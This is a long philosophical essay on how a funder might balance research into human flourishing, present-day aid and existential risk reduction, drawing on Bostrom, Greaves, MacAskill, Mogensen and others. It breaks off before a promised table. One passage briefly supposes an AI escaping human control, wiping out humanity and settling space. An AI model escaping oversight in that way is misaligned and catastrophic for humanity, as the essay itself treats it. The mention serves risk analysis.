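# Finding out what human flourishing is, improving lives now, and avoiding existential catastrophe: how to balance the three

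## What is being balanced against what?

Human flourishing means a life or a society going well, in whatever way turns out to matter. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about what that way is, and nobody can describe the best lives or societies in any detail. Meanwhile, many people suffer from illness and poverty that others could relieve, and humans have begun to build technologies that might kill everyone or allow one regime to rule forever. Someone who wants to do good on a large scale therefore has to decide how to divide money, talent and time among three aims: finding out what flourishing is, improving lives now, and avoiding a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.

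A foundation with $100 million to spend might have three applicants. A research institute proposes twenty years of work on what makes lives go best, involving philosophers, long-running psychological studies and a few volunteer communities trying out different ways of living. A health charity would buy medicines and bed nets and save lives this year. A security group would work to prevent an engineered pandemic and to make it harder for any government to become a permanent world dictatorship. Each could use the whole sum. To allocate it sensibly, the trustees need some idea of what each applicant offers, which is hard to state without taking sides in philosophical disputes.

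### What the research institute would be looking for

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as an example of a good that is valuable only as a means. Most writers since Derek Parfit in 1984 have sorted theories of wellbeing into his three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want or, in more careful versions, what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

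These theories often lead to the same conclusions, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy them. They lead to different conclusions about a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's. A machine that never breaks down can give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you would most value, such as that of writing a great novel. You would not know that you were in it. A simple hedonist has to say that plugging in would be good for you. A desire theorist can object that you wanted to write a novel, and that on the machine you never do. A list theorist can add that real achievement is missing.

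*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reported a survey of around 2,000 philosophers that included this question. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13% of the 1,642 who answered it would enter the machine and 77% would not. But the entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the case as a quick refutation of hedonism. Pleasure comes most easily to people who pursue other things for their own sake, so a hedonist can explain why we would be attached to real novels and real friends even if pleasure were all that benefited us. The machine also doesn't decide between the two remaining families of theories. For that, the encyclopedia uses John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about the alternatives, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that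 counting grass would then be the best life for her, while others find this absurd.

More data alone would not end such disputes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any theory of wellbeing ultimately rests on reflective judgement, even if it uses empirical evidence. A psychologist who measures how satisfied people are with their lives has already assumed something about what matters. Wellbeing may also not be the only thing of value. Welfarists think it is, while others would add, for example, fairness or beauty.

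The institute's project may make sense even if moral realists are wrong to believe that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that the practical question remains for anti-realists, who deny that such facts exist. Where a realist asks which moral view is correct, an anti-realist can ask about "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". People can clearly be wrong about what those preferences are. In an example from the literature on wellbeing, a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood must choose between staying a monk and becoming a cook or a gardener outside. He stays because he has no conception of the alternatives. He may be making a mistake by his own standards, and we can recognise this without assuming that objective values exist.

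Even after the translation, a realist expects a single right answer, whereas an anti-realist has to allow that people might still want different things after the best reflection they are capable of. In that case, the institute might return with several answers, and the next job would be to find a society in which people who hold them can live together.

### What the security group would be preventing

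The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or some other permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides these catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

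| Class | What happens | Example | Does identifying it take a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered pathogen kills everyone | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can later put right | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving great wealth and no one to enjoy it | Yes |
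| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for ever | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys those prospects | Yes |

An observer with no moral opinions could, in principle, check whether humanity had died out or its technology had stopped advancing. Applying the other two classes requires a view about value, because Bostrom counts a future as dismal if it realises only a small part of the value it could have had. If a mature civilisation put all its members into experience machines, where they lived long and blissful lives, a hedonist might regard this as close to the best possible outcome, while an objective list theorist might call it a flawed realisation, and so an existential catastrophe on a par with extinction. Bostrom allows for a future like this, full of very happy minds but lacking some other crucial ingredient. Deciding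 which futures the security group should try to prevent therefore depends partly on the research institute's question of what flourishing is.

This difficulty is hard to avoid by redefining existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the available definitions and concluded that only those restricted to extinction avoid evaluative terms altogether. Such definitions leave out cases that worry people just as much, including an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the world permanently. One can recognise extinction without an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, but one needs an axiology to say how bad extinction would be. If the value of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction forfeits an enormous amount. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting"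 views, which are concerned, roughly, with making people better off and see little or no value in creating additional happy people. Those who give very strong priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction bad. Greaves expects that even they would count a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, so they could support the security group's work on preventing takeover without supporting its work on preventing extinction.

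Many outcomes can be judged without a finished theory of human flourishing. Bostrom gives the example of a small population eking out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused. It is hard to think of a serious moral view on which this would be a success.

Greaves argues that a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow should still count as an existential catastrophe, even though it might not be permanent, because what matters is how much probability has shifted from good futures to bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly defines lock-in as civilisation's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Values, institutions and the distribution of power can all lock in, for instance through a permanent world government or through AI systems that enforce a constitution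 indefinitely. A lock-in can be good, catastrophic or only slightly worse than it could have been, though even a slight loss can add up to a great deal if it lasts for ever.

Such outcomes are a typical concern of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists go further and hold that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-run future.

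### Two kinds of uncertainty

The trustees do not know how likely a pandemic is, or whether the security group can make one less likely. This is uncertainty about facts. They may also be unsure whether possible future people matter as much as the patients the health charity would treat. This is moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral principles are correct. It would remain even if they knew every fact.

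The standard tool for handling factual uncertainty is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100), and A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

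Philosophers have not settled whether moral uncertainty can be treated in the same way. To average across moral theories, the trustees would have to compare how much is at stake on each. They would have to decide, for example, how many deaths on a utilitarian's scale equal one violated right on a Kantian's, and there is no agreed way to make such comparisons.

### Where the aims collide

Learning takes time, and if the foundation funds only the institute, people the charity could have saved this year will die before the first results come in. The risk of catastrophe also accumulates in the meantime. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Bostrom notes that this comes to 9.5% over a century, and over the institute's twenty years it comes to about 2%. The Review used this figure to discount future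 benefits, not as a forecast, but any steady risk accumulates in this way.

How much harm a delay does depends a good deal on who has to wait. Bostrom regards even several million years as brief for a civilisation that might last billions, provided that humanity gets through them safely, whereas a patient with malaria may die within days without treatment.

Guarding against catastrophe can in turn narrow the search for what is good. If small groups could one day build weapons that kill everyone, governments might respond by watching everybody, and Bostrom warns that this would bring another existential risk, a repressive regime that nobody can remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a stylised version of the choice, in which a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock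 in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future with neither problem is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99, and accepting it 95. The authors chose the numbers to make their point, and a large enough risk of extinction would reverse the result. Still, the government in their example would reduce the diversity of lives and ideas that the institute needs.

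Helping people now competes with the other two aims mainly for money and attention, and expected-value calculations can strongly favour reducing existential risk. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which would allow at least ten million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. If the foundation's $100 million could buy that reduction, the price would be a dollar a life, which no health charity could match. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok.

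The calculation's result depends heavily on its premises. It treats creating a future life as equal in value to a similar life already under way. It also assumes that someone can distinguish a grant that lowers the risk by one in a hundred million from one that does nothing or makes matters worse. And it leaves out any special duty to people alive now, which MacAskill, himself a longtermist, accepts as a real consideration.

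Sometimes one decision affects all three aims. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) asks whether societies should speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow it down and invest first in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Fixing the most urgent problem first gives little guidance here, because disease and society's unreadiness for powerful AI are both urgent.

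### Where they support one another

The aims of the foundation's three applicants conflict less than they appear to. People alive today would be among the victims of an engineered pandemic, so MacAskill thinks that obligations to the present generation generally strengthen the case for work on survival. Vaccines and protective equipment developed against the worst pandemics also help against ordinary ones. The institute's findings could change what the health charity does, because if relief from misery matters more than income, treating depression may do more good than some programmes that make people richer. Extinction would end the search for what is good, and a thorough dictatorship could forbid it. Bostrom wants philosophical inquiry to continue while humanity avoids irrevocable mistakes, and sees the two as parts of one strategy.

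Forethought takes this further by adapting an idea from Rawls, who held that there are "primary goods", such as health, wealth and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. Societies may have primary goods too. Forethought's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low level of catastrophic risk, along with conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as open options and the habit of reflecting on values. Just as a teenager with no career in mind still has reason to get an education, a society can improve its position before it knows where it wants to go. Forethought uses the term "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

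The order in which a civilisation gains these goods may matter as much as which ones it gains. Technology, one of these goods, cures diseases, but Bostrom points out that a civilisation might be doomed if it acquires certain powers before it has the insight and coordination to handle them. A health charity could fund biotechnology as a source of cures while a security group funds work to guard against it.

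## If we do not know what is good, why put survival first?

Bostrom has given two arguments for putting survival first. One depends on how big the future could be and on the assumption that it would be worth having. The other starts from the premise that we may not know what is worth having. Someone can reject either argument and accept the other, and critics have objected to them on different grounds.

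### The size of the future

Bostrom set out the argument from size in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a civilisation spread across many of them could support enormous numbers of people, so many potential lives are lost each year that humanity fails to settle space. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should still care far more about safety than about how fast technology advances. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, whereas extinction wastes them all. A utilitarian should therefore accept ten million years of delay to cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

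Bostrom's cautious figure of ten million billion future lives assumes that nobody leaves Earth. With space settlement, he puts the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience if future minds run on computers. He admits that several of the inputs are guesses, but an error of a factor of a thousand would hardly affect the argument.

He borrows a thought experiment from Parfit to show why extinction differs from other disasters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and nearly all of its possible history may lie ahead.

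Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, comes from this reasoning. He does not treat avoiding existential catastrophe as an absolute duty, even for people moved by impersonal concern, since he accepts that there are other moral ends. He thinks unrestricted altruism is scarce, and he offers the rule as a way to direct it where it will do the most good. He also distinguishes Maxipok from the rule of choosing whichever action has the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction always remains, following that rule would mean assuming that we are all about to die whatever we do, and Bostrom argues that the best response would then be to start partying.

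The argument from size works only if the future is good on balance. If the average future life were bad, a larger future would be worse, and the same reasoning would favour extinction. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some optimists are guarded on this point. Parfit wrote in 2011 only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity could achieve something extraordinary, but says he is describing its potential, not predicting its future. A pessimist can agree about that potential and still expect us to waste it.

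### Keeping our options alive

Bostrom's other argument appears under this heading in his 2013 paper. Our understanding of axiology may be confused, he writes, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is great option value (the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known) in preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is good and to steer towards it. To do that, we have to avoid existential catastrophe. He wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions:

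- (a) far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than we have now;
- (b) far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
- (c) far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
- (d) values that did not become corrupt on the way there and, if possible, became better.

Coordination and technology expand what people can do. Intelligence and judgement help them foresee the results of each choice, and sound values make them likely to choose well. A civilisation could meet conditions (a) to (c) and still use its powers terribly, so (d) matters a good deal.

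Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone means well and agrees on a future, there is still an existential risk, because that future might be dismal in some way that nobody noticed when choosing it.

He does not recommend that humanity stand still until it knows better, and he compares us to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can last a long time on the launch pad and a very long time in space, but if it hovers to save fuel, it will crash when the fuel runs out. It needs to burn fuel faster for a while to escape the Earth's gravity. Similarly, humanity may have to pass through a less stable period to reach a safe one, though nobody knows the best route.

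Ignorance about value sometimes makes a decision easy. Suppose that an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect that matters. We are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would do no good, so Bostrom says we have reason to prevent the event. Extinction is a harder case, because someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness will think that survival may be a mistake. The reply from ignorance is that survival leaves a chance to correct the mistake later. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that humanity, if it survives, always has the option of letting itself go extinct, whereas extinction is irreversible. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that humanity should ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, in the fairly unlikely case that it decides after long deliberation that a quick end would be best.

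### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of +100, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a value of −80. Extinction has a value of 0. If humanity survives but carries on without finding out what is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

Now suppose that our descendants will learn which kind of future they are in, and can and will always stop if it is the bad one. The bad branch is then worth 0 instead of −80, and survival is worth 60. The option to stop adds 32, which more than doubles the value of survival.

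But people in bad futures might be much less willing or able to stop. If they would stop only 10% of the time, survival is worth 60 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 80 = 31.2, and the option to stop adds just 3.2. It adds so little because people could stop in all the good futures, where they have no reason to, but in only a tenth of the bad ones. Together, these make up 64% of futures. If that 64% were spread evenly across good and bad futures, the option would add about 20.

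The table repeats the calculation for a worse bad future, with a value of −200.

| Who would stop if their future were bad? | Value of survival if a bad future is worth −80 | Value of survival if a bad future is worth −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28 | −20 |
| Everybody | 60 | 60 |
| People in 64% of futures, good and bad alike | 48.5 | 31.2 |
| People in every good future and 10% of bad ones | 31.2 | −12 |

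In the right-hand column, whether survival is worth having can depend on the option to stop. People in bad futures would have to stop at least a quarter of the time for survival to break even.

### Why bad futures are hard to stop

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, says that an option has value if the future is uncertain, losing the option is irreversible or very costly, and whoever holds it later can act on what they have learned. Humanity's prospects are uncertain and extinction is close to irreversible, but Rozendal doubts whether our descendants could act on what they learn. They would need both the power to change course and the motivation to do so for moral reasons. People with both would probably be wise, altruistic and well coordinated, and such people are unlikely to be living in a terrible future.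 The futures that worry us are mostly those in which people have great power but lack wisdom or coordination.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an article by Brauner and Grosse-Holz that the thesis builds on, applies the same objection to settling space. They expect nearly all of the future's value or disvalue to come from space settlement, because most future beings would live there, so the option they consider is staying at home. To use that option well, future decision-makers would need to understand what settlement would be like, have better values than ours, and act on those values against strong economic incentives. They would also have to prevent any group from setting out on its own. A civilisation that could do all this would probably settle space fairly decently if it went. Most of the expected harm comes from civilisations with indifferent or malicious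 rulers, who would not choose to stay at home.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers. They suppose an even chance that, after ideal reflection, we would care mainly about preventing suffering, and an even chance that those who control the future are indifferent to whatever we would care about. Indifferent rulers produce a future worth −100 if preventing suffering matters most and −5 on a more balanced view. Good rulers produce −10 in the first case and +100 in the second. The option to stay at home changes only the −10, which becomes 0 because good rulers who discovered that preventing suffering matters most would not go. If the four cases are equally likely, the average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, which is still negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and there the option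 was worth 0.07.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the objection as a question: if the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and agree to end it, why would it be a dystopia? The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, who says that if people start settling other star systems before they have thought collectively about morality, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on anything afterwards.

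A means of ending humanity would be dangerous in itself. Rozendal points out that if a small group of altruists could end humanity when the future looked bleak, another small group could do so when it looked wonderful. In the example with a bad future worth −80, the option to stop adds 3.2, but that gain would be cancelled if people in good futures wrongly used the option just over 5% of the time. Bostrom says that a means of collective euthanasia might be beneficial only if we had first become wise enough not to use it by mistake.

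These figures are all illustrations, and nobody knows how often people in bad futures would manage to stop. It probably depends on why the future is bad. A society that created millions of conscious machines, believing they felt nothing, might switch them off when it found out they were suffering, but a society that knew and did not care would keep them running. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the option to stop is worth more to someone whose doubts about the future are mainly moral, since better-informed descendants could resolve them. It is worth nothing to someone whose main fear is that our descendants will not be altruistic.

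### Should preventing extreme suffering come first?

Some people conclude that our priority should be to prevent futures with suffering on a vast scale, a danger they call "s-risk". Bostrom notes in his paper that some states may be much worse than death, and that one could add a category of "hellish" severity to his classification of risks, but he does not explore the subject further.

The suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare it to factory farming, which people developed because they like meat, not because they want to hurt animals. A future civilisation might create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds to do its work, run its experiments or provide entertainment, and ignore how they felt. Some suffering might also be deliberate, for instance if one power made minds suffer to blackmail another that cared about them. One commenter on the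 forum post doubts that human control would be much protection, because many people believe in harsh retribution or would punish outsiders and dissenters severely.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that option value gives people concerned about future suffering little reason to work on preventing extinction. The usual advice to them is to help humanity survive and let wiser descendants decide whether preventing suffering matters most. Gloor replies that if careful altruists end up in control, they will already have averted most of the bad futures, so leaving the decision to them protects against suffering only where protection is least needed. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. If so, the time to act is before that point, and we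 may be better placed to act than anyone later.

How far to follow Gloor depends partly on how likely such futures are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deliberate cruelty will be rare compared with deliberate kindness. Future people might share the values we would have on reflection, or might care about different things, but they have no particular reason to value exactly what we would hate. They would probably spend many more resources on making happy minds than on making miserable ones. This gives some comfort to anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering, but much less to someone who thinks creating happy beings has little value, because settling space would still multiply total suffering.

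Even someone strongly concerned with suffering need not favour human extinction. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1958 that if our only aim were to minimise suffering, we should welcome a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that this overlooks other animals. A world without humans would still contain wild animals that starve and fall ill, so Smart's conclusion follows only if the weapon kills them too. An engineered pandemic, one of the main extinction risks, would be unlikely to spread to distantly related species. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish all suffering, argues that only humans or their successors could ever relieve suffering in nature.

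Other writers with similar values are less hopeful. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has said that he no longer supports work on existential risks other than advanced AI. Gloor thinks that some efforts against extinction may be harmful from this point of view, but he makes an exception for AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An AI that escaped human control might wipe us out and then settle space itself, creating minds that suffer. Preventing that could therefore appeal both to people who want humanity to survive and to people who mainly want less suffering.

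### Reasons for survival that do not depend on stopping

Critics of the option-value argument generally still give it some weight. In the passage quoted in the forum post, Gloor says that option value still makes reducing extinction risk quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after long reflection, there would be some suffering left to prevent, and our descendants might make a discovery that changed how we ought to think about it.

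People could also use better knowledge for things other than stopping. Bostrom wrote about recognising value and steering towards it, which people in good futures could do too. Suppose that, in the worked example, they use what they learn to raise the value of a good future from 100 to 110. That adds 6 in expectation, nearly twice as much as stopping adds when it works in a tenth of bad futures. People in good futures are the most likely to be able to do this, so the link between good outcomes and capable people now favours survival. But if bad futures are worth −200, the expected value of survival is still negative, because the extra 6 only raises it from −12 to −6.

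Although Brauner and Grosse-Holz give option value little weight, they conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation, for reasons that do not require anybody to stop. If humanity dies out, another species or an extraterrestrial civilisation may eventually settle our part of space. Its values would probably overlap less with ours than our descendants' values would, so a pessimist about humanity should be even more pessimistic about the replacement.

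The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough estimate for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, in which case future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering. They also assume that people will spend forty times as much on altruistic ends as on malicious ones. On these figures, our descendants would relieve about twice as much suffering as they would deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound. The estimate also assumes that people pursuing their own interests would do no harm on average, whereas the critics' main worry is that they would.

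A more practical benefit is that work to prevent extinction usually also helps against lesser disasters. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to wreck civilisation than to kill everyone. Survivors of such a disaster might rebuild with worse values, or develop dangerous technology in a desperate race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that preventing these effects matters about half as much for the long run as preventing extinction. Rozendal, who found option value to be small, also relies on this benefit.

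We may have reasons to want humanity to continue that don't depend on the welfare of future people. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a recent view that humanity's existence has value of its own. An older version comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes. Adams sees the human future as a shared project, made up of the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope for a more just society, and thinks we owe it some loyalty.

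Mogensen is sceptical of one argument of this kind, which compares humanity to a great painting that we should preserve even if we could replace it with something better. It makes sense to preserve things that are valuable on the whole. But if humanity's future would contain so much suffering that a utilitarian would prefer extinction, that is evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. Anyone who wants to conserve what is valuable must also consider the species and ecosystems that humans are destroying.

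### Survival as a gamble

Mogensen also tests some common assumptions about which moral views favour survival. Many people think that adding a miserable life to the world makes it worse, while adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers have inferred that extinction would be better, since a few future lives are bound to be miserable and the happy ones would add no value to offset them.

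Mogensen shows that this does not follow. Suppose a world contains only Afryea, whose lifetime welfare is 5, and we add two people with barely good lives, at 1 each. On this view, Afryea's world was not better without them. Now suppose we change the newcomers' welfare from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5. This is plausibly an improvement, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. If the world with Afryea alone were better than this improved world, it would also be better than the world with the two barely good lives, which the view denies. So adding one bad life and one good life has not made Afryea's world worse, which means the good life has neutralised the bad one. Similar reasoning shows that extra happy lives can neutralise good things too, so people who hold this view will also find it hard to show that survival is better.

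Most of the calculations above use expected value, but many people would give extra weight to the worst outcomes when so much is at stake. Mogensen examines a model by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in which this extra weight leads to a preference for extinction. The model's unit of value is one year of very good life.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable future | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
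| Extinction this century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Middling future | nearly 99 in 100 | 10¹¹ |
| Long and very happy future | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a much higher expected value than extinction. A cautious person might instead start from the worst outcome and weight each possible improvement on it by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. Squaring cuts the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one. The value of survival is then about minus two trillion, so extinction looks better. A milder adjustment than squaring can also make extinction look better.

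Mogensen objects that the model treats extinction as safe. An AI that killed us might go on to do worse things than humans would, and we can predict our own values better than those of whatever might replace us. We are also uncertain how much happiness and suffering the rest of the universe contains. When Mogensen adds a large uncertainty of this kind to every outcome, even extremely cautious people prefer survival. The size of that uncertainty is also an assumption, so the reply shows only that caution need not favour extinction.

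Being unsure what is good may itself count against survival. Suppose we could average across moral theories. Utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare think that any life above zero makes the world better. Others think a life has to exceed some higher level, say 10, before it does. Someone who divides their confidence equally between the two should act roughly as if the level were 5, and so treat a life at 3 as making the world worse. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory of this additive kind with a level below zero, so nothing offsets the theories with higher levels. Similarly, inequality is bad on some theories and neutral on others, but good on no sensible theory. A person who does not know which theory is right may therefore have to judge the future less favourably than a convinced utilitarian would.

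### Improving the future that survives

The critics' arguments about option value are not arguments for letting humanity die out. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* explicitly rejects increasing extinction risk, and calls for putting some effort into improving the futures in which we survive. Bostrom could agree with much of this, because his definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently dismal futures, so following Maxipok already means trying to prevent them. The objection applies to the narrower claim that preventing extinction is enough to keep our options open.

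There is still disagreement about where money should go. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, distinguishes risks to the number of individuals in the long-term future from risks to how well their lives go. Extinction is the extreme case of a risk to numbers. The institute argues that the less confident we are that human expansion would be good, the more resources we should move towards improving the quality of future lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want to fund both, but they give extinction a prominent place because it is urgent and they can name specific risks and reasonable ways to reduce them, whereas it is much harder to improve people's values today and be confident that the improvement will last for millions of years. They allow that this could change if values are about to become fixed, because work on values would then be urgent too.

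## What is it worth to learn more about what is good?

If humanity survives, it gains time to find out what to do with its future. The value of that time depends on how much better people would choose once they knew more. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, and they calculate it before subtracting the resources spent on learning. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the idea to moral questions. They count as moral information anything that ought to change your confidence in a basic moral claim, whether an argument, an intuition or an experience.

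### A choice between two policies

Suppose a society must choose between two policies but does not know which of two moral views is true. Its credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.6 in the first view, H1, and 0.4 in the second, H2. For now, assume that both views measure value in the same units.

| | Value if H1 is true | Value if H2 is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
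| Policy B | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Learn which view is true, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the society chooses now, it should pick policy A and expect 6. If it could learn the truth first, it would pick A if H1 is true and B if H2 is true, and get 10 either way. The information is therefore worth 4. All of that value comes from the 40% chance that H2 is true, in which case the society switches to B and gains 10. If H1 is true, it keeps A and gains nothing. A society that would choose A whatever it learned would gain nothing from the inquiry.

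Information is also worth less to people who are already nearly sure. With a credence of 0.95 in H1, the society can expect 9.5 from policy A, and learning the truth adds only 0.5.

Thinking about values can also reveal unnoticed options. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange they have found. Any division looks like a gain for one and a loss for the other, until they talk and discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the 1960s, I. J. Good proved that, under broad conditions, evidence about facts cannot lower a rational person's expected utility if gathering it uses no time or other resources. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for values. Suppose you value an option at 6, then discover that it has two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 4. You can choose the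 version worth 8 instead of accepting the average. Reflecting on your best option therefore has positive expected value if it uses no resources, you think the option's versions might differ in value, and you do not expect reflection to raise or lower your opinion of the option on average. If each round of reflection does use resources and the gains keep shrinking, you should stop when you expect the next round to gain less than those resources are worth.

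### How reliable are the answers?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of a foundation with $10 million to spend. Malaria nets provide a year of healthy life for every $100, so the whole sum would buy 100,000 years. The foundation could instead fund a campaign to get laying hens out of cages, which would improve a year of life for 3,800 hens per $100. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that this has no moral value, but gives 1% credence to the view that a better year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy years. Its expected value is 38,000 healthy years, so the nets are the better choice.

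But there is a 1% chance of discovering that the money could do 3.7 million more years' worth of good, an expected gain of 37,000 years. Buying 37,000 years with nets would cost $3.7 million, so the leader should pay up to that much for an answer that is certain to be right before spending the $10 million. If the payment has to come out of a fixed total budget, the limit is about 27% of that budget.

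Moral inquiry does not give certain answers. If the leader thinks that the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because the nets would still seem better even if most philosophers favoured the hens. An inquiry has to be this reliable because the leader starts out so confident. In the two-policy case, where the society is much less sure, an inquiry that is right 60% of the time still adds about 0.5 to the expected value of the choice.

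It is hard to know which of these figures is realistic, because we can't test moral philosophers' conclusions the way we check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest looking at how often study has changed your moral views and how much difference each change made. They discuss the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may only show that people are overconfident. They accept that people often overreact to new arguments, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

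*Moral Uncertainty* also points out that earlier generations' moral views helped to sustain slavery and the subjection of women. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to be broadly right. This is a good reason to think we have a lot to learn, but weaker evidence that research will teach it to us. The book also cites the influence of philosophers such as Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer, but a philosopher can be influential and wrong. It estimates that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on asking what we ought to do. With so little spent, even fairly unreliable research might be worth more than it costs, if people act on the results.

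### How long is it worth waiting?

Learning takes time, and a catastrophe might happen first. To keep the calculation simple, assume that acting now secures the 6, that the society learns nothing until the end of the wait, and that a catastrophe in the meantime leaves nothing. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving *T* years is 0.99^*T*, so waiting has an expected value of 10 × 0.99^*T*. This is more than 6, so waiting is better, if the wait is under about 51 years. If the risk is 10% a year, waiting is better only if it takes under 5 years.

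The table gives the longest worthwhile wait, in years, including for inquiries that may give the wrong answer.

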